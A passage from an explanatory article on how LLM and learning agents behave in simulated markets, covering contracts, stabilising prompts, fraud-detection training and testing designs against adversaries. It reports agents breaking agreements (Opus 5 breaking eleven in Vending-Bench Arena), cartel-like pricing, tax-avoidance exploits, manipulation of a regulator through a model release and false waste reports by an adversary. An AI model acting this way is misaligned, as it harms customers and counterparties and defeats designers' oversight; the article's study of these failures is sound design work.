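| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers used the measured payoffs, without running further games, to calculate what would happen if users kept switching to more successful models. With no arrangement, the more cooperative models lost users. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that handled the arrangement badly lost users, especially GPT-4o. The calculation suggests that selection can favour cooperation if the rules make it profitable.

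In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players. But they also allow an equilibrium in which everyone defects, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. In practice, reputation worked worst. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record at all. Giving them more information about past partners made the results slightly worse.

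Scores under contracts also varied widely around the average. Gemini 3 Flash, when answering without prior reasoning, scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. Some of Gemini's gain probably came from less careful players. But Claude's score has a wide margin of error, and each match-up ran only three times.

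### Contracts between learning agents

Contracts had worked earlier for agents that learn by trial and error. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Under the paper's example contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5, and the payments cancel if both defect.

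Under this contract, a player whose partner cooperates loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player loses 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so cooperating is better either way. The players also have a reason to sign, since each expects to lose 1 with the contract and 2 without it.

The researchers also tried contracts in larger simulations. In one, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if agents keep a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract that rewards agents for each piece of waste they remove makes cleaning worthwhile. Letting agents give rewards to one another without a contract doesn't solve the problem, because a selfish agent has no reason to reward the cleaners once the river is clean.

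In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents learned to reach the best joint result. Ordinary training did less well in the harder simulations, where agents had to judge a contract's value while still learning how to behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents first practise under random contracts, then learn which ones to propose and accept. In nearly all the harder simulations, the agents then did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was a two-agent simulation with enough apples that the agents rarely got in each other's way.

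Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that self-interested agents will reach the highest possible total payoff if the choice of contracts is wide enough. The proof assumes that only one agent can propose a contract. That agent takes the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than without a contract. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents can propose contracts.

The simulation also enforced every payment automatically. In Vending-Bench Arena, by contrast, Opus 5 could break eleven agreements because nothing held it to them.

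Reliable enforcement can also help a cartel. Suppose the two drinks shops from the first section sign a contract under which a shop that charges $2.50 pays the other $10, with the payments cancelling out if both charge $2.50. A shop that cuts its price alone keeps $8 of its $18, less than the $10 it would earn at $3.00. If the other shop cuts its price, staying at $3.00 brings in $10 of compensation, while matching the cut brings in $9. Each shop therefore earns more by charging $3.00, whatever the other does.

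The contract that secures this cartel works the same way as the one that stops the dumping. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm people outside the agreement. A designer who allows contracts should therefore include those people's payoffs when deciding which contracts to enforce.

### Safer prompts and training

A designer who controls the agents can also change how they behave. *Agent Bazaar* tries this in two markets that fail for different reasons, using prompts and training.

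In the market called The Crash, five firms sell one product to 50 customers for 365 days. Each unit costs the seller $1, and customers buy from the cheapest firm they can see. When each customer compared three firms, a price war bankrupted 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4. The survivors had little competition left, so average prices ended at about three and a half times cost, which hurt customers. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their average price was 1.94 times cost.

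As a safeguard, the researchers prompted some firms, which they called stabilising firms, never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' prices down. When customers saw only one firm each, having three stabilising firms out of five kept the bankruptcy rate between 13% and 20%. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of Gemini's firms still failed with three stabilising firms, but only 7% failed when all five were stabilising. When customers compared all five firms, the bankruptcy rate was at least 65% with every model, even when all five were stabilising.

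The researchers say that stabilising firms reduced bankruptcies for every model, but when customers compared three firms, GPT's bankruptcy rate was 67% with no stabilising firms and more than 80% with three. Each version ran only three times, so the difference may be due to chance.

Prices in the stable markets were between 1.45 and 2.69 times cost. These prices are better for customers than the prices after a crash, but firms that all refuse to follow a price cut come close to being a cartel.

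The other market, The Lemon Market, has twelve sellers and twelve buyers of used cars. One fraudster controls several of the sellers and advertises poor cars as better ones. If the rating of one of these sellers drops below 0.3, the fraudster replaces that seller with a new identity whose rating starts at 0.8. The researchers programmed this behaviour, so the experiment tests how well buyers protect themselves, not whether a model would choose fraud.

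Three sellers controlled by the fraudster took less than 5% of revenue. When the fraudster controlled nine, they took between 10% and 17%, and the number of purchase attempts per round fell from about ten to six. Honest sellers were therefore harmed too, because they lost customers who had become suspicious. Prompting buyers to check prices, ratings and descriptions cut the fraudulent sellers' share of revenue by about 30% in the one case reported, which had Gemini buyers and six fraudulent sellers.

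The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning. As its results improved, the training made the markets harder by removing stabilising firms or adding fraudulent sellers. In The Crash, ordinary firms competing alongside the trained ones survived 68% of the time, up from 0% before training. In The Lemon Market, detection of fraudulent sellers rose only from 88% to 92%, and the trained buyer's purchase rate from honest sellers was only between 17% and 33%. A buyer can reliably avoid fraud by refusing to buy, so a designer should count the good deals a buyer misses as well as the bad ones it avoids.

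The researchers compared models by averaging four measures into an Economic Alignment Score. The trained model scored 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. The next-best model, which is 45 times larger, scored 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38.

The four measures are stability, integrity, welfare and profit. Integrity covers how well buyers detect and avoid fraud. Welfare is the market's survival rate, which doesn't include what customers pay. Five firms that fixed a high price and kept it all year could do well on stability, welfare and profit. Each measure is relative to the best model in the comparison, so a model's score can change when another model joins, even if its own behaviour stays the same.

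The trained model's lead is partly to be expected, because its training rewarded some of what the score measures. It also practised against opponents that didn't learn. A fraudster that did learn might sell a few good cars to keep its ratings up, and *Agent Bazaar* doesn't test how the trained buyer would cope with that.

### How agents adapt to the designer

Agents that learn or plan will look for the most profitable behaviour the new rules allow, which may not be what the designer wanted. In the supply-chain competition, agents kept placing huge orders on the first day even after the organisers introduced a storage charge and raised it fivefold.

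*The AI Economist* reports an early example in which agents learned to lower their average tax rate by alternating between high and low incomes. The agents earn income over ten tax periods, and an automated planner sets the tax rates at the start of each one. The agents alternated their incomes when the top tax rates were lower than the rates on smaller incomes.

Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 10 units earned in a period and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 10 units in each of two periods pays 4 + 4 = 8. An agent that earns 20 in one period and nothing in the next pays 4 + 1 = 5, so shifting income into one period saves 3 units on the same total. If the designer averaged income over the two periods before applying the rates, both agents would pay 8. The loophole exists because the system taxes each period separately, which is similar to the problem with measuring welfare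 only once.

The planner was learning too, so each side kept changing the conditions the other faced. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the researchers made this process more stable by letting agents adapt to random taxes before the planner started learning. *The AI Economist* reports that the planner improved both welfare and the balance between equality and productivity, despite the tax avoidance. A rule can therefore be worth keeping even if agents partly evade it, provided the designer measures its benefit after they have adapted.

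Agents can also influence which rule the designer chooses. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a game in which two traders, Alice and Bob, each pick a language model to bargain for them. A regulator predicts the equilibrium under each of several sets of market rules and picks the set with the fairest result.

With four language models available, the regulator chooses Market 4. Alice then releases a fifth model.

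| Situation | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release, Market 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| After the release, if the regulator stays with Market 4 | not given | not given | 0.976 |
| After the release, Market 8 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator stayed with Market 4, Alice would use the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore moves to Market 8, where neither trader uses the new model. Alice still gains 0.03 and Bob loses 0.04, because the possibility of her using it was enough to make the regulator change the rules.

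Shapira and colleagues calculated the effect of adding a model in more than 50,000 such games, using results from earlier bargaining, trading and persuasion experiments. In about a third of the cases where the addition helped one trader and hurt the other, neither trader used the new model. The researchers chose which models to add, and no agent planned a release, so these figures show that the opportunity exists but not that anyone has exploited it.

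They conclude that market rules must adapt to new technology. In their calculations, when the regulator left the rules unchanged, its measure of fairness or efficiency worsened in about 40% of cases. But in the example with Alice and Bob, the manipulation works because the regulator does adapt. A regulator that can predict the effect of a release might do better to restrict the new model in Market 4, if it has that power.

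Training can have similar loopholes. *Agent Bazaar* added a penalty to keep its model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The penalty applied to each word or word fragment that the trained model treated differently from the original. The formula sometimes made the penalty negative, which rewarded drifting, and the training collapsed. Squaring the difference fixed this, because a square can't be negative.

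### Simulate, attack, revise, retest

Because agents adapt, a designer should treat each repair as a proposal to test. A practical order of work is:

1. Simulate the economy with the proposed score and rules, and record everyone's payoffs, including those of customers and other people the agents affect.
2. Attack the design by training or prompting an adversary to exploit it, under both an absolute and a relative score.
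3. Revise the score, the rules or the agents, preferably one at a time so that the cause of any improvement is clear.
4. Retest with the old attacks and with a new adversary that has learned under the revised design.

In the two-territory game, a designer might start by scoring governors on treasury plus welfare and charging them 3 units for dumping, paid to the common fund. In the first simulation, governors feed their people and don't dump. The designer then attacks the rules by adding an adversary scored by its lead over its neighbour, which gains 2 by dumping. The designer changes the rule so that the charge goes to the neighbour, and the adversary now loses 1 if it dumps.

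A new adversary may learn to make false reports of waste, each worth 6 units to a governor scored by its lead. The simplest fix is to check every report against the simulation's log. If the designer wants agents to settle claims themselves, as they would have to in a real market, a penalty for false reports may be enough. Suppose one false report in ten succeeds and the other nine each cost the liar F units, paid to the fund. The average gain from a false report is 0.1 × 6 − 0.9F, so the penalty has to exceed two-thirds of a unit to make lying unprofitable.

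The retest needs the new adversary because the old one learned under the old rule and may never have tried false reports. The old attacks are also worth running, since a later change might make them profitable again. For example, if the designer lowers the charge to 2.25 units, a governor scored by its treasury still loses by dumping, but one scored by its lead gains half a unit.

The designer should also repeat the tests with every model that will take part. The written ban on collusion helped with Grok-4 Fast but made matters worse with GPT-5 Mini, so a designer who had tested only Grok would have approved it.
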